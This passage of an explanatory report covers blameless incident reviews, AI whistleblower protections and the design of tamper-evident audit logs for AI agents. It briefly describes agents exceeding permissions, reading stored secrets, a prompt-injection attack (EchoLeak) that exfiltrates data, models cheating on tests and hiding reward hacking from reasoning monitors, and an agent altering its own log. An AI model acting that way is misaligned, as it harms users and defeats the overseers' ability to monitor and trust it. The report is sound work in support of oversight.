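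Edmondson found instead that investigators detected more errors in the units whose members rated their nurse manager and their unit more highly, according to Psych Safety's *Learning from Mistakes Is Easier Said Than Done*, a summary of her 1996 paper. Her explanation was that the detected rate depends both on how many errors people make and on how willing they are to report them. Her descriptions of the units fit this. According to Harvard Magazine's *Secret Errors Kill*, a nurse in a punitive unit who had made a mistake told her, "I was made to feel like a two-year-old who had been bad". Managers of the more open units discussed their own mistakes with staff.

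Some invented numbers show how a safer unit can look worse:

detected errors = errors made × share that comes to light

A unit with a punitive manager makes 20 errors a month, of which 30% are discovered, so investigators count 6. A better-led unit makes 12, but 75% are discovered, so they count 9.

The study cannot show that Edmondson's explanation, which she arrived at after a result she had not expected, is correct. Nobody knew the true number of errors, so units with popular managers may have made more of them. The study also covered only eight units, and with a sample that small, a correlation must exceed about 0.71 to be significant at the usual 5% level. Units differ in ways unrelated to leadership, such as how many drugs their patients need. Other research on nursing units has linked careful safety practices to fewer reported errors, especially where nurses trust their manager, so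 a high number of reported errors does not prove good leadership.

There is stronger evidence that staff report only a fraction of their errors. *Use of Chart and Record Reviews to Detect Medication Errors* cites a comparison at Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston, in which independent reviewers found about 1,000 errors for every one that staff had reported. Few workplaces can have a gap that large, but an AI developer that starts protecting staff who report errors should expect reports to rise at first. If executives mistake the rise for a decline in safety and put pressure on the teams with the most reports, staff will soon report fewer errors.

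### Reviewing an incident without blame

Many software companies try to put this into practice with a blameless review, or blameless postmortem. After an incident, the people involved build a timeline together, and each explains what they saw, what they believed and why their action made sense to them at the time. The written review usually refers to them by role and ends with a list of repairs, each with an owner and a deadline. "The engineer should have been more careful" is not an acceptable finding, because it doesn't specify a repair anyone could make.

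In the case of the engineer with the dead switch, the participants in such a review would find out why the update moved the control and why nobody told her. If they discover that she ignored a direct warning, they should stop the review and hand the matter to a separate disciplinary inquiry. The company has to publish that rule beforehand, or staff will suspect that every review is really a disciplinary hearing.

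Blameless reviews fail when managers use what staff disclosed against them in promotion decisions. They also fail when nobody checks that the fixes were made, because staff conclude that speaking openly is pointless. Some companies protect people by leaving their reasoning out of the written account. OpenAI's August report on the Hugging Face breach did this for the decision of 27 June, although a review could have explained the on-call staff's reasoning without identifying them.

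### Where an employee can take a concern

A review begins only after something has gone wrong, so an employee who thinks something is about to go wrong needs someone to tell. No single channel suits every concern.

| Channel | Good for | How it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Line manager | Quick repairs by someone who knows the project | The manager owns the deadline, or made the mistake |
| Safety team | Technical judgement, and comparison with other projects | The team can advise but not stop the work |
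| Anonymous route | Complaints about powerful colleagues | Investigators can't easily ask questions, and details may give the sender away |
| Board | Concerns about the chief executive | Directors meet rarely and rely on executives for information |
| Regulator | Legal power to demand documents and impose penalties | It is slow, and may have no power if nobody broke a law |

At OpenAI, staff may have raised concerns with people in authority to no effect. In October 2026, twenty Democrats in the US House of Representatives wrote to the company about its treatment of whistleblowers. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'*, reports their claim, taken from the New York Times, that two employees had warned executives months before the Hugging Face breach. The two reportedly complained that OpenAI monitored its newest models poorly during testing, and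 the executives answered that testing needed to be quick to keep the releases on schedule.

If that account is accurate, a better hotline to the same executives would not have helped. The employees needed a second route that bypassed those executives, such as a director with a budget for outside technical advice. Anonymous routes also work better if an investigator can send questions back through the system without learning who sent the report. Whoever receives a concern should reply to the sender, because people who hear nothing tend to give up or take the concern outside the organization.

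### OpenAI's exit agreements and the right to warn

Until 2024, former OpenAI employees could lose a lot of money for taking concerns outside the company. OpenAI asked departing staff to sign a lifelong promise not to disparage it. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left that year, refused to sign and put at risk nearly $2 million in vested equity (a stake in the company he had already earned). OpenAI backed down after press coverage (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026, *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*).

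In June 2024 Kokotajlo and twelve other current and former AI company employees published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Eleven of the thirteen had worked at OpenAI, according to VentureBeat's *More OpenAI researchers slam company on safety*, and the other two at Google DeepMind. They asked AI companies to commit to four principles:

1. A company will not make or enforce agreements that forbid criticism over risks, or punish such criticism by withholding vested equity.
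2. It will provide a verifiably anonymous way to raise concerns with its board, with regulators and with an independent organisation that has relevant expertise.
3. It will support open criticism, and let current and former staff raise risks with the same bodies and with the public, as long as they protect trade secrets.
4. It will not retaliate against people who publicly share confidential information about risks after other processes have failed.

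Companies object that open channels leak trade secrets. William Saunders, a former OpenAI researcher who signed the letter, answers part of this objection in *My Perspective On "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence"*. He separates trade secrets, which would help a rival copy a system, from other confidential information, such as internal discussions. Publishing a training method would give competitors something to copy, while revealing that a test ran without monitors would not. The distinction is harder to apply when the flaw is in the training method, and the fourth principle leaves employees to judge whether other processes have failed. An independent body with technical staff and a duty of secrecy would help with both problems, since employees could give it all the details without making them public.

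The dispute escalated in early October 2026, when OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been the main technical contact for METR, the outside group that investigated the Hugging Face breach. The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) quotes posts in which he wrote that the only reason OpenAI gave him was the way he had communicated with METR, and that it put nothing in writing. He believed the real reason was his repeated warnings that the company was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think. Balesni denied leaking intellectual property. Scripps News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* describes a letter to OpenAI's oversight bodies in which the researchers said he had removed sensitive details from material before sharing it.

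OpenAI said the three had broken clear policies on sensitive information and that its investigation had found "a significant breach of trust" beyond what their letter described. In the statement, reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after 'significant breach of trust'*, the company denied that the firings had anything to do with safety concerns and said it would remain "extremely forgiving" of good-faith mistakes.

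Outsiders can't tell from this who is right. But a just culture also has to show the remaining staff what conduct is unacceptable, and OpenAI has not done so. It has a fair reason to keep personnel matters private, but it could have said what kind of information the researchers mishandled without publishing the evidence against them. Staff who don't know which conversations with outside auditors could get them fired will probably have fewer of them. In September, about three weeks before he lost his job, Korbak wrote that he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI did and very happy to be allowed to say so, as The Standard's *OpenAI says three staffers fired for mishandling 'sensitive' info* reports.

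### What the law protects

The California Legislature's *SB 53*, in force since January 2026, legally protects some AI workers who report concerns. All employees of frontier developers are protected when they report breaches of the act. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* explains that only "covered employees", those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, are also protected when they report a catastrophic risk that breaks no law. The largest developers must offer covered employees an anonymous internal channel, send monthly updates to the person who made a report, and inform directors at least quarterly, except any director the report accuses.

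Employees can sue over retaliation, and California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, according to Greenberg Traurig's *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector* (2025). Early drafts of the bill also protected contractors, who often outnumber employees in the AI industry, but legislators removed that protection before passing it, according to San Francisco Public Press' *California's New AI Safety Law Created the Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*.

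Article 87 of the European Union's AI Act applies the EU's 2019 whistleblower directive to people who report breaches of the Act. The directive covers more people than SB 53, including contractors and former staff. It lets them report directly to an authority and protects public disclosure in some cases, such as when the authorities have failed to act or the danger is imminent. If an employer penalizes a worker who has made a report, the employer must prove that the report was not the reason.

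The United States has no federal equivalent. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* in May 2025. It would cover current and former employees and contractors nationwide. Grassley tried to pass it by unanimous consent in late September 2026, but it was still pending in November, according to The Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026). It will lapse if Congress does not pass it before the session ends in early January 2027. A separate proposal, the FRONTIER Act, might replace state laws on frontier AI safety, including California's, according to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026). Its sponsors are still revising it.

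These laws leave a gap for dangers that break no law. Korbak's warning is an example, because a developer may well be acting legally when it trains a model whose reasoning its staff can no longer follow. The EU directive would offer little help to someone who reported this. SB 53 might protect a safety researcher who did, but only if the report concerned a catastrophic risk, which Counsel Stack's *California § 1107* (2025) defines as a foreseeable and material risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing over $1 billion in damage. The danger also has to be "specific and substantial", and a gradual loss of oversight is hard to describe that way. Even then, SB 53 protects reports to people with authority inside the company and to public authorities, not to METR or a newspaper.

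Workers also may not know until much later whether what they saw was illegal. In November 2026 California sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face breach, alleging a public nuisance and unfair business practices (Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026)). A court may take years to decide whether the July evaluation was unlawful, but an engineer who saw the agents online in May had to decide that week whether to speak. Whistleblower laws usually require only a reasonable belief that someone broke the law, but few engineers can judge that without a lawyer. Grassley's bill would reduce this problem by also protecting workers who report that a company has failed to respond properly to a specific danger to the public.

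### When managers search the logs for culprits

Legal protection may do little for someone who reports a concern if the company can find another reason to dismiss them, and detailed logs make that easier. A manager who wants to get rid of an engineer for speaking up could search a year of the audit trail for rules the engineer broke, and would probably find some, because almost everyone breaks a rule in a year.

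AI companies already investigate their staff closely. In early 2024 OpenAI advertised for an "insider risk investigator" to analyse "anomalous activities", according to Futurism's *OpenAI Fires Researchers for Leaking Information*. Constantin, citing the House Democrats' letter, reports that before the firings in October 2026 OpenAI checked the three researchers' personal phones and found that they had turned on disappearing messages in chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then at Redwood Research, a safety organisation. Other staff may not distinguish between a check of personal phones and a review of activity logs. People who expect a search have a reason to talk where no record is kept, and investigators then can't recover the conversation in which somebody first voiced a doubt.

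Logs can also clear people. The best evidence for the engineer with the dead switch is a record that she clicked it. A developer that wants staff to accept the recorder has to limit what managers can do with it. It can bar them from searching safety logs by employee name, record every search, and release entries for discipline only when someone outside the chain of command sees evidence of recklessness or theft. British Airways had a union representative to keep pilots' names from management. Few AI researchers have a union, so most would need an elected colleague or an outside ombudsman in that role.

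An AI company can promise that admitting a mistake or reporting a danger will not prompt managers to search its logs for a culprit. It cannot rule out such searches altogether, since an employee might steal a model.

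## Deciding what an AI system's recorder must capture

Investigators can use a log to clear the engineer who clicked a switch that didn't work only if the log recorded the click, so someone has to decide what to record long before an accident. The best guide is what an investigator will want to know. Suppose she is investigating the retailer whose agent deleted 400 genuine customer accounts while removing duplicates. She will have six main questions, and answering each one requires certain fields in the record.

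- What did people tell the agent to do? She needs the user's request and the system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer places before every request.
- What information reached it? This means every file, web page, message and tool result, in the form the model received it. If a database returned 2,000 rows and the harness passed on the first 200, the agent never saw the rest.
- What did it do? The log should have each command with its parameters, time and result, including commands that failed or that a safeguard blocked.
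- Who authorised it? She needs the agent's identity, the person or other agent it was working for, and its permissions at that moment.
- Which version was it? The answer covers the model, the system prompt, the harness and the tools, plus settings such as temperature, which controls how much chance enters the model's choice of words.
- Which people intervened? Every approval, correction and stop belongs in the record, with who made it and what they could see when they did.

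An investigation can depend on version numbers. In May 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok began bringing up an alleged white genocide in South Africa in unrelated conversations. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) recounts that xAI blamed a change to the system prompt. A log that identified only the underlying model might have shown no difference before and after the change.

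EchoLeak was a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot. An attacker could send an email with hidden instructions and get the assistant to reveal confidential data, without the user doing anything. Researchers reported the flaw and Microsoft fixed it, but Ezell and colleagues point out that outsiders still can't tell whether Copilot mistook the hidden commands for the user's, or identified them as malicious and complied anyway. To find out, an investigator would need the email, the intermediate prompts and the model's reasoning text.

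The recorder should also capture information the system requested but didn't receive. A customer support agent might give generic advice because the order database had received too many requests that minute and refused its lookup. If the log holds only successful lookups, the investigator can't tell why the advice was generic.

### How six existing lists compare

Several groups have listed what to record, for different machines and purposes. Winfield and colleagues wrote their 2022 draft standard for social robots, and Ezell and colleagues wrote their list for software agents. Experts who met in Singapore in May 2026 set out an auditability principle that authorised people must be able to reconstruct and verify an agent's decisions and actions. In August 2026 a coalition of more than 120 organisations, including Nvidia and Cisco, proposed the Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE), whose members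 would report incidents and preserve the evidence. Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* describes the evidence they would keep.

The other two lists are legal requirements. Article 12 of the European Union's AI Act covers systems that the Act classes as high-risk, and UN Regulation 157 covers cars that can steer themselves within a lane while the driver does something else.

| List | Instructions | Information received | Actions | Authority | Version | Human intervention |
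|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Draft ethical black box | Text commands | Sensor readings, sound, images | Movements, replies, decisions | Responsible person, but no permissions | Recorder's version; robot's version is optional | Only as commands |
| Ezell and colleagues | System and user prompts | External information, tool results | Reasoning, outputs, attempted and completed tool calls | How the agent got access to each tool | Model, system and tools, with change logs | No separate entry |
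| Singapore auditability principle | Inputs | Inputs, retrieved information | Tool calls, parameters, outcomes, reasoning | In a separate principle on identity | Not listed | Not listed |
| SAFE draft, as reported | Prompts | Agent traces | Tool calls | Identities, permissions, credentials | Not listed | Not listed |
| Article 12 | Not listed | Matched data and reference database, for remote biometric identification only | Events relevant to risk and monitoring | Not listed | Events relevant to a substantial modification | Who verified a match, for remote biometric identification only |
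| UN Regulation 157 | Activation by the driver | Not listed | Emergency manoeuvres, requests to take over, failures | Whether the car or the driver was in control | Software version | Driver overrides |

The draft ethical black box is the most exact of the six, specifying each field down to the number of characters. It stores both the robot's time and the recorder's in case the two clocks disagree. It records each of the robot's decisions as a code with an optional reason. One sample record, for example, shows a left turn with the reason "obstacle detected". By May 2022 the team had built recorders for two small robots, the e-puck and the MIRO, according to Robohub's *A draft open standard for an Ethical Black Box* (2022).

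But the draft makes little of this compulsory. Every sensor, motor, command and decision field is optional, presumably because robots have different parts. A manufacturer could comply with a recorder that stored little more than the time and a checksum, a short code for detecting damaged data. The draft requires the name and contact details of a responsible person, but not the robot's version number. A standard for agents should be stricter, since nearly all agents have prompts, tool calls and versions to record.

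The draft also requires data to flow only from the robot to the recorder, so that the recorder cannot affect how the robot behaves. This is a good rule for agents too, but it prevents a robot from using the recorder to answer a user who asks "Why did you just do that?" Winfield and colleagues hoped that robots could do this, and they concede in a footnote that it would break the rule.

An error in the draft shows why entries need serial numbers as well as times. In its sample log, a user's "Halt" and a later "Run" have the same timestamp, to the tenth of a second, although several records from the following seconds lie between them. The order of the records reveals the mistake here, but an investigator who had to merge logs from several machines by time alone could not tell whether the user's last command had stopped the robot or started it.

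The Singapore principle's list of reasoning to capture includes the influence of retrieved information on the agent's decisions, which no recorder can capture. A recorder can store the web page that an agent read and the command it issued next, but someone has to infer whether the page caused the command and defend that conclusion. The list also includes rejected plans, which a recorder can capture only if the model wrote them down.

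SAFE's list of what to record is the best on authority but weak on human decisions, at least in the version that Axios reports. The Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026) says reviews would extend to monitoring and human operations, which reviewers would struggle to assess without a record of what the humans decided. The proposal is still a draft, and Cybersecurity Dive notes that OpenAI and Anthropic do not belong to the alliance behind it.

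### What the law requires so far

Article 12 of the EU AI Act mostly states what logs are for and leaves developers to decide what to record. A high-risk system must be able to log events automatically throughout its lifetime. The logs must help people spot risks and major modifications, and monitor the system after it is on the market and in use. The article gives a minimum list only for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a police database. That log must record the start and end of each use, the database searched, the data that produced a match and the people who verified the match.

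Engineers have to decide for themselves which log fields serve these purposes. appliedAI Institute's *Record-Keeping* suggests logging each time the system produces an output, along with version numbers for the data sets and a unique number for each run that built a model. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that such technical logs are not enough where people and AI systems share the work. Many serious failures happen because people were confused about who was responsible for what, or because nobody exercised oversight, and a list of inputs and outputs does not show either.

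Most high-risk duties were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force six days earlier and postponed them. As of December 2026, Article 12 is therefore not yet binding. It will apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems in the areas listed in Annex III of the Act, and from 2 August 2028 to systems that are high-risk under Annex I, which covers products already subject to EU safety law. Even after those dates, it will probably not cover the retailer's agent, because tidying a customer database is not one of the listed uses.

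UN Regulation 157 already requires the cars it covers to carry a recorder, the Data Storage System for Automated Driving, which logs a short list of events. These include the automated system switching on or off, asking the driver to take over, starting an emergency manoeuvre and detecting a serious failure. Each entry has a date, a time and, where relevant, a reason, and the software version must be identifiable. GRVA, the UN working party on automated vehicles, agreed that the main purpose is to monitor safety and establish when the automated system was in control. Courts and insurers may also use the data, but GRVA did not regard liability as the primary goal.

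Investigators can use this recorder to establish whether the driver or the car was steering, but not why the car braked on an empty road, because it does not store camera data. Specialists have been working on a fuller data set. *Regulatory preparation for ADS approval* (Chen and Hynd, 2025) gives advice for a wider UN regulation on automated driving, covering the data needed for both incident investigation and safety monitoring. GRVA has moved its guidance on the recorder into the annexes of that regulation, and Sweden has asked whether Regulation 157 will be amended to match.

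An AI agent's recorder also needs to capture when control passes between the agent and a person. An agent may work alone for hours, stop for an approval, take a correction and carry on. If the log records each handover, an investigator can tell which decisions a person had the chance to prevent.

### Why a list of actions cannot show what was allowed

Suppose the retailer's log records only that the agent deleted 400 rows from the customer table at 14:02:12. The engineer may have given the agent permission to delete accounts. Or she may have given it read-only access, and it found a password in a configuration file and used that. Or she may have told it to ask before deleting anything, but the database couldn't enforce her instruction. The log entry is the same in each case, but the first case points to a bad decision about permissions, the second to a break-in, and the third to a missing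 safeguard.

A successful command shows only that the computer accepted it. Once OpenAI's agents had administrator access to Artifactory, the service could accept their commands as an administrator's, and a log of accepted commands might have looked like routine maintenance. An agent's permissions can also be much wider than anyone intended. Ezell and colleagues mention an agent with remote access to a user's computer that made changes the user had not wanted, until the computer no longer worked.

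The recorder should store the access decision with each action: the agent's identity, the credential it presented, the rule that applied, and whether the system allowed or refused the request. Software can produce these entries automatically if the rules are written in a form it can check. SecurityWeek's *Cybersecurity Alliance Drafts SAFE Guidelines for Sharing AI Incident Data* reports that Amazon has released Cedar, a language for writing access rules, as open source.

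The recorder should save the permissions an agent had when it acted. After an accident, a sensible engineer first revokes the agent's right to delete anything. An investigator who looked only at the current settings a week later would wrongly conclude that the agent had bypassed its access controls.

When one agent starts another, the second agent's log entries need to include the number of the run that launched it, so that the chain of runs can be traced back to a person. Otherwise an investigator can see that an agent followed instructions but not who gave them. The log should identify each credential by a name or a one-way fingerprint, never by the password itself. OpenAI's agents read hundreds of stored secrets in July, and if a log contained working passwords, other agents could read them there too.

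### Where to put the recorder

A developer can record an agent at several points, each of which misses some of what the agent does. Suppose the retailer's agent writes a short script to copy the customer table to an outside server and runs it with one command.

The software that runs the model logs the text going in and coming out, including any script the model writes, but this log does not show whether the script ran. If a second model checks the first one's commands for danger, the recorder should also capture the checker's inputs and outputs. Otherwise nobody can tell whether the checker approved the script or never received it.

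The harness records the command and the reply. It is the best single place for a recorder because it connects the user's request with the model's output and the tool's result. Justin Boitano of Nvidia told Axios that the harness is the flight recorder and "has visibility into everything the agent is doing", but this overstates what it captures. If a command runs a script that sends 500 requests and prints only "done", the harness logs one command and one word. If the script continues in the background after the session ends, the harness logs nothing more.

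The database is one of the agent's tools, and its log shows which rows the script read and which account it used. If 50 agents share that account, the log can't identify the one responsible.

Network equipment can record where data went, when, and how much. Encryption usually hides the contents, and a deletion inside the company's own machine never crosses the network. Still, traffic records capture activity that nobody thought to log elsewhere. A network scan set off OpenAI's alert on 27 June.

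The host, the computer the agent works on, can record every program that starts and every file that changes, including what the script does in the background. It has no information about the user's request or events on other machines. Someone with administrator rights may also be able to alter its log. TRACE, a project the Linux Foundation has taken on, tries to base such records on the processor's security features.

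A sensible design puts the main recorder in the harness and keeps the other logs to check it against. All the logs need the same run number and synchronized clocks, because matching them up without these could take an investigator weeks. The agents' message board at OpenAI shows why one log per agent is not enough. One agent's harness could record that the agent wrote a note in Artifactory, and a second harness could record that another agent opened a file there. An investigator who wants to know which agents read a particular note would do better to start with Artifactory's own log.

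### What reasoning text adds

Many models write out their reasoning before they act. Investigators can use this text to distinguish events that look the same from outside. An agent that skips some software tests, for example, may have overlooked them or may be cheating. Ezell and colleagues cite an OpenAI evaluation in which the agent's reasoning contained the plan to cheat by skipping tests. In the retailer's case, finding the sentence "same address, so same customer" in the recorded reasoning would save the investigator days.

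The text is also model output, and it may leave out what drove the behaviour. Ezell and colleagues cite 2023 research by Miles Turpin and others, who in one experiment showed models example questions whose right answer was always (A). The models then tended to choose (A) for new questions too, and defended their choices with plausible arguments that hardly ever mentioned the pattern.

Training can make a model's written reasoning less reliable as evidence. OpenAI researchers found in 2025 that if they penalised a model strongly for reasoning about reward hacking, it could learn to cheat without mentioning it in the reasoning text. An audit trail should therefore record whether training rewarded or penalised anything in that text, so that an investigator who finds innocent reasoning can tell whether the model was trained to produce it.

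Doubts about this evidence became public in 2026, when Tomek Korbak warned that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think. The warning was one researcher's judgement, not backed by published measurements. OpenAI's own detectors monitor a model's internal activity as well as the text.

Recorders should keep the reasoning text, and investigators should treat it like testimony from a witness who may be mistaken. Where the text mentions something the agent did, investigators can check it against the record of the agent's actions. If the agent wrote that it had compared customers' dates of birth, the record should include a database query for those dates a moment earlier.

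### The record of one short run

Here is what the retailer's recorder might contain if it had all six kinds of field. The names and numbers are invented.

| No. | Time | Recorded by | Entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14:00:05 | Harness | Run 2291 starts for user ops-17. Model 4.2, system prompt 31, harness 8.0, database tool 2.6, temperature 0.7 |
| 2 | 14:00:05 | Access control | Run 2291 may read and delete customer accounts under rule 12. Engineer E3 widened the rule on Monday; manager M1 approved it; no test on file |
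| 3 | 14:00:06 | Harness | Request to remove duplicate customer accounts |
| 4 | 14:00:31 | Harness | Query for accounts that share an address. Database returns 790 accounts at 390 addresses; model receives the first 50 |
| 5 | 14:01:10 | Model software | Reasoning text: same address, so same customer; keep the oldest account at each address |
| 6 | 14:01:58 | Harness | Approval screen shown to ops-17, with the number of accounts (400) but no names |
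| 7 | 14:02:01 | Harness | ops-17 approves |
| 8 | 14:02:11 | Access control | Delete command allowed under rule 12 |
| 9 | 14:02:12 | Database | 400 accounts deleted for run 2291; copy of the rows saved |
| 10 | 14:02:20 | Harness | Agent reports that it removed 400 duplicates. Run ends |

An ordinary action log would contain only entries 4, 8 and 9, without the rule number, and from it the investigator would learn only that the agent searched for shared addresses and deleted accounts. The full record also shows that the user approved the deletion in three seconds without seeing any names, so the approval screen gave him little chance of noticing that the "duplicates" were married couples and flatmates. The agent had received only 50 of the 790 accounts, and entry 5 suggests that it never compared names. Entry 2 leads the investigator to the engineer and the manager. Because the database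 kept a copy of the deleted rows, the retailer can prove that the accounts were genuine and restore them.

The record doesn't explain why the manager approved a wider rule without a test. For that, somebody has to ask him.

### How much there is to store

Real runs can be far longer than ten entries. Suppose an agent takes 2,000 steps, where a step is one output from the model and the result that comes back, and each step adds 8 kilobytes (kB) of text. Suppose also that the developer carries out 30,000 such runs. These inputs are assumptions, chosen to give a sense of scale:

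2,000 steps × 8 kB = 16 MB per run

16 MB × 30,000 runs = 480 GB

All of it would fit on one ordinary disk. But at each step the model receives much more than 8 kB, because the harness sends it the earlier conversation again. The whole of this input is called the context. If the context is 400 kB and the recorder saves all of it every time, the total is 50 times larger:

2,000 steps × 400 kB = 800 MB per run

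800 MB × 30,000 runs = 24 TB

Assuming storage costs 2 cents per gigabyte per month, the smaller store costs about $10 a month and the larger one $480. A company that can afford to run 30,000 long agent sessions can afford either, so the price of storage is not a good reason to leave text unrecorded.

Images need much more storage. An agent that works through a web browser may take a screenshot at every step, and at 500 kB each, these would add 30 TB. Robots' camera images also take up a lot of space. The draft specification for an ethical black box includes a sample camera image of 307,200 bytes and suggests saving one about every ten seconds. That is about 2.7 GB a day, or twice that in the text encoding the draft prescribes.

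Most of the 24 TB is repetition, which a recorder can avoid by storing only what changes from one step to the next. At 8 kB a step, the context reaches 400 kB after 50 steps. If that is the limit, the harness then has to drop or summarise older material. If the recorder logged only additions, an investigator would think that the agent still had an instruction from step 3 when it made its mistake at step 900, although the harness had removed it long before. The recorder must therefore log removals and summaries too. It should also save the complete context periodically, so that one damaged entry does not prevent investigators from reconstructing the rest of the run. Doing this every 100 steps adds 8 MB per run and brings the total to 720 GB.

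Sampling saves more space but is a bad way to prepare for an accident. A company that kept a random 5% of its runs would need only 24 GB, and could estimate quite well how often its agents make common mistakes. But if a single run caused a disaster, there would be a 95% chance that the company had thrown the record away. It is better to keep the text and actions of every run and sample only the bulky data. The robot standard similarly records motor readings every two seconds, camera images every ten, and commands whenever they occur.

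A developer who stores only the request and the settings may be unable to reproduce a failure by running the agent again. Ezell and colleagues recommend keeping the settings for such reruns, including the random seed, the number that starts the sequence of chance choices. But even with the same seed, a rerun may differ from the original because the web pages, files and other agents that the first run encountered may have changed. The developer may also have retired the model.

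The arithmetic can also differ between runs. Computers round the results of their calculations, so the order of an addition can affect the answer. In standard double precision, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. A server that handles many users' requests together may add numbers in a different order depending on how busy it is. The difference is tiny, but it can change which word is chosen when two are almost equally likely, and every later step then builds on a different text. Even if each step had a 99.9% chance of coming out the same, all 2,000 steps would match in only about 13.5% of reruns (0.999^2000 ≈ 0.135).

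Reruns are more useful for testing an explanation. The retailer's investigator could start 100 copies of the agent from entry 4, give each the recorded rows instead of the live database, and count how many delete the accounts. She could then tell the agent in the system prompt that people who share an address may be different customers, and repeat the test. Both tests work only if the recorder saved exactly what the model received.

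## Making the record hard to falsify

The retailer's investigator can rerun the agent from entry 4 of its log only if that entry hasn't changed since it was recorded. She may not see it for weeks, and in the meantime people with a reason to alter the log may have access to it. For example, the manager who approved wider deletion rights without a test would probably want entry 2 changed.

### Who might change it

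| Who | Possible motive | What they could reach |
|---|---|---|
| An intruder | To hide the break-in | Anything on the machines they control, including logs and secret keys stored there |
| An employee | To hide a mistake or a skipped check | Whatever their job gives them access to, which for a database administrator is a great deal |
| The company | To avoid a lawsuit or bad publicity | Everything on its own systems, including backups and the software that writes the log |
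| The recorded agent | To earn a better score, free up disk space or obey an instruction hidden in a web page | Any file or account its tools can open, plus anything it breaks into |

The company is the hardest to guard against, because it can order its administrators to lift any restriction they have set. An intruder with administrator rights can also lift restrictions until someone notices. Engineers therefore try to make changes to the record detectable as well as difficult.

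### Storage that only accepts additions

Append-only storage accepts new entries but doesn't allow old ones to be changed or deleted. The recorder runs on a separate machine, with credentials that only let it add entries. The agent has no credentials for the log. The account that controls the storage settings belongs to someone who doesn't run the agents.

If the retailer had kept its log in the same database as its customer accounts, the engineer who expanded the agent's permission to delete rows could easily have included the log by mistake. *aiAuthZ* (2026) describes a design that avoids this, in which the log is on another machine and the software that runs the agent holds no keys. Some cloud storage can also lock a file so that even the customer's own administrator can't delete it for a fixed period.

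These measures work well against an agent and most employees. But someone with enough authority can change the settings, edit an entry and change the settings back, and the log would look as if nothing had happened.

### How a hash chain exposes a changed entry

A hash function turns any piece of data into a short fingerprint of fixed length, called a hash. SHA-256, a widely used hash function, produces a 32-byte hash. Changing a single comma in the data gives a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to find two pieces of data with the same hash.

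In a hash chain, each entry's hash also depends on the hash before it:

h_i = H(h_{i−1} || e_i)

Here e_i is entry number i, H is the hash function, and || means joining two pieces of data end to end.

This example uses a toy hash function that multiplies the previous hash by 7, adds the number in the new entry, and keeps the last three digits. The chain starts from 0, and the entries are three facts from the retailer's run. An employee later changes the middle one from 3 seconds to 45, so that the user seems to have thought longer before approving the deletion.

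| Entry | Original number | Stored hash | Number after the change | Recalculated hash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Accounts found | 790 | 790 | 790 | 790 |
| 2. Seconds taken to approve | 3 | 533 | 45 | 575 |
| 3. Accounts deleted | 400 | 131 | 400 | 425 |

For entry 2, the original calculation is 790 × 7 + 3 = 5,533, which leaves 533. With 45 in place of 3, the result is 5,575, which leaves 575. An investigator who recalculates the chain sees that 575 does not match the stored 533. If the employee also replaces the stored hash, entry 3 no longer matches, because 575 × 7 + 400 leaves 425 but the log has 131.

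The employee can replace that hash too. The whole chain is then consistent, and the investigator can detect the change only if someone kept a copy of the original final hash, 131, where the employee couldn't reach it. With SHA-256 the forger has slightly more work, but an ordinary laptop could recalculate a chain of a million 8-kilobyte entries in under a minute. (The toy function has a further weakness that SHA-256 lacks. Replacing 3 with 1,003 leaves the hash at 533.)

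Cutting off the end of the log is even easier. If the employee deletes entry 3, the first two entries still form a valid chain. Numbering the entries does not help, because removing the last one leaves no gap.

A secret key makes forgery harder, because nobody can calculate valid hashes without it. But an intruder who takes over the recorder can steal the key. *NovaFabric* (2026) credits Bruce Schneier and John Kelsey with a method from the 1990s that limits the damage. The recorder derives a new key for each entry and destroys the old one, so an intruder cannot calculate valid hashes for altered versions of earlier entries. The method does not protect against a company that kept the first key, because the company can derive all the others from it.

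### Proving that one entry belongs to a log of a million

Checking a single entry in a plain hash chain against the final hash is cumbersome, because the investigator needs every later entry. In a log of a million 8-kilobyte entries, that means about 4 gigabytes on average, most of it about other people.

A Merkle tree avoids this. The recorder hashes each entry, then joins the hashes in pairs and hashes each pair, and repeats this until a single hash, the root, covers the whole log. Laurie, Messeri and Stradling, in *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0*, give an example with seven entries. To check the fourth, an investigator needs the entry itself and three hashes from the log's owner:

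1. She hashes entry 4.
2. She joins the hash of entry 3 to her result and hashes the pair. The new hash covers entries 3 and 4.
3. She does the same with the hash that covers entries 1 and 2, so that her result covers the first four.
4. She adds the hash that covers entries 5 to 7, and compares the result with the root.

If the two match, entry 4 was in the log when somebody calculated that root. Each extra hash in the proof roughly doubles the number of entries the tree can hold. Twenty hashes are enough for 1,048,576 entries, so at 32 bytes per hash, a proof for one entry in a log of a million takes 640 bytes.

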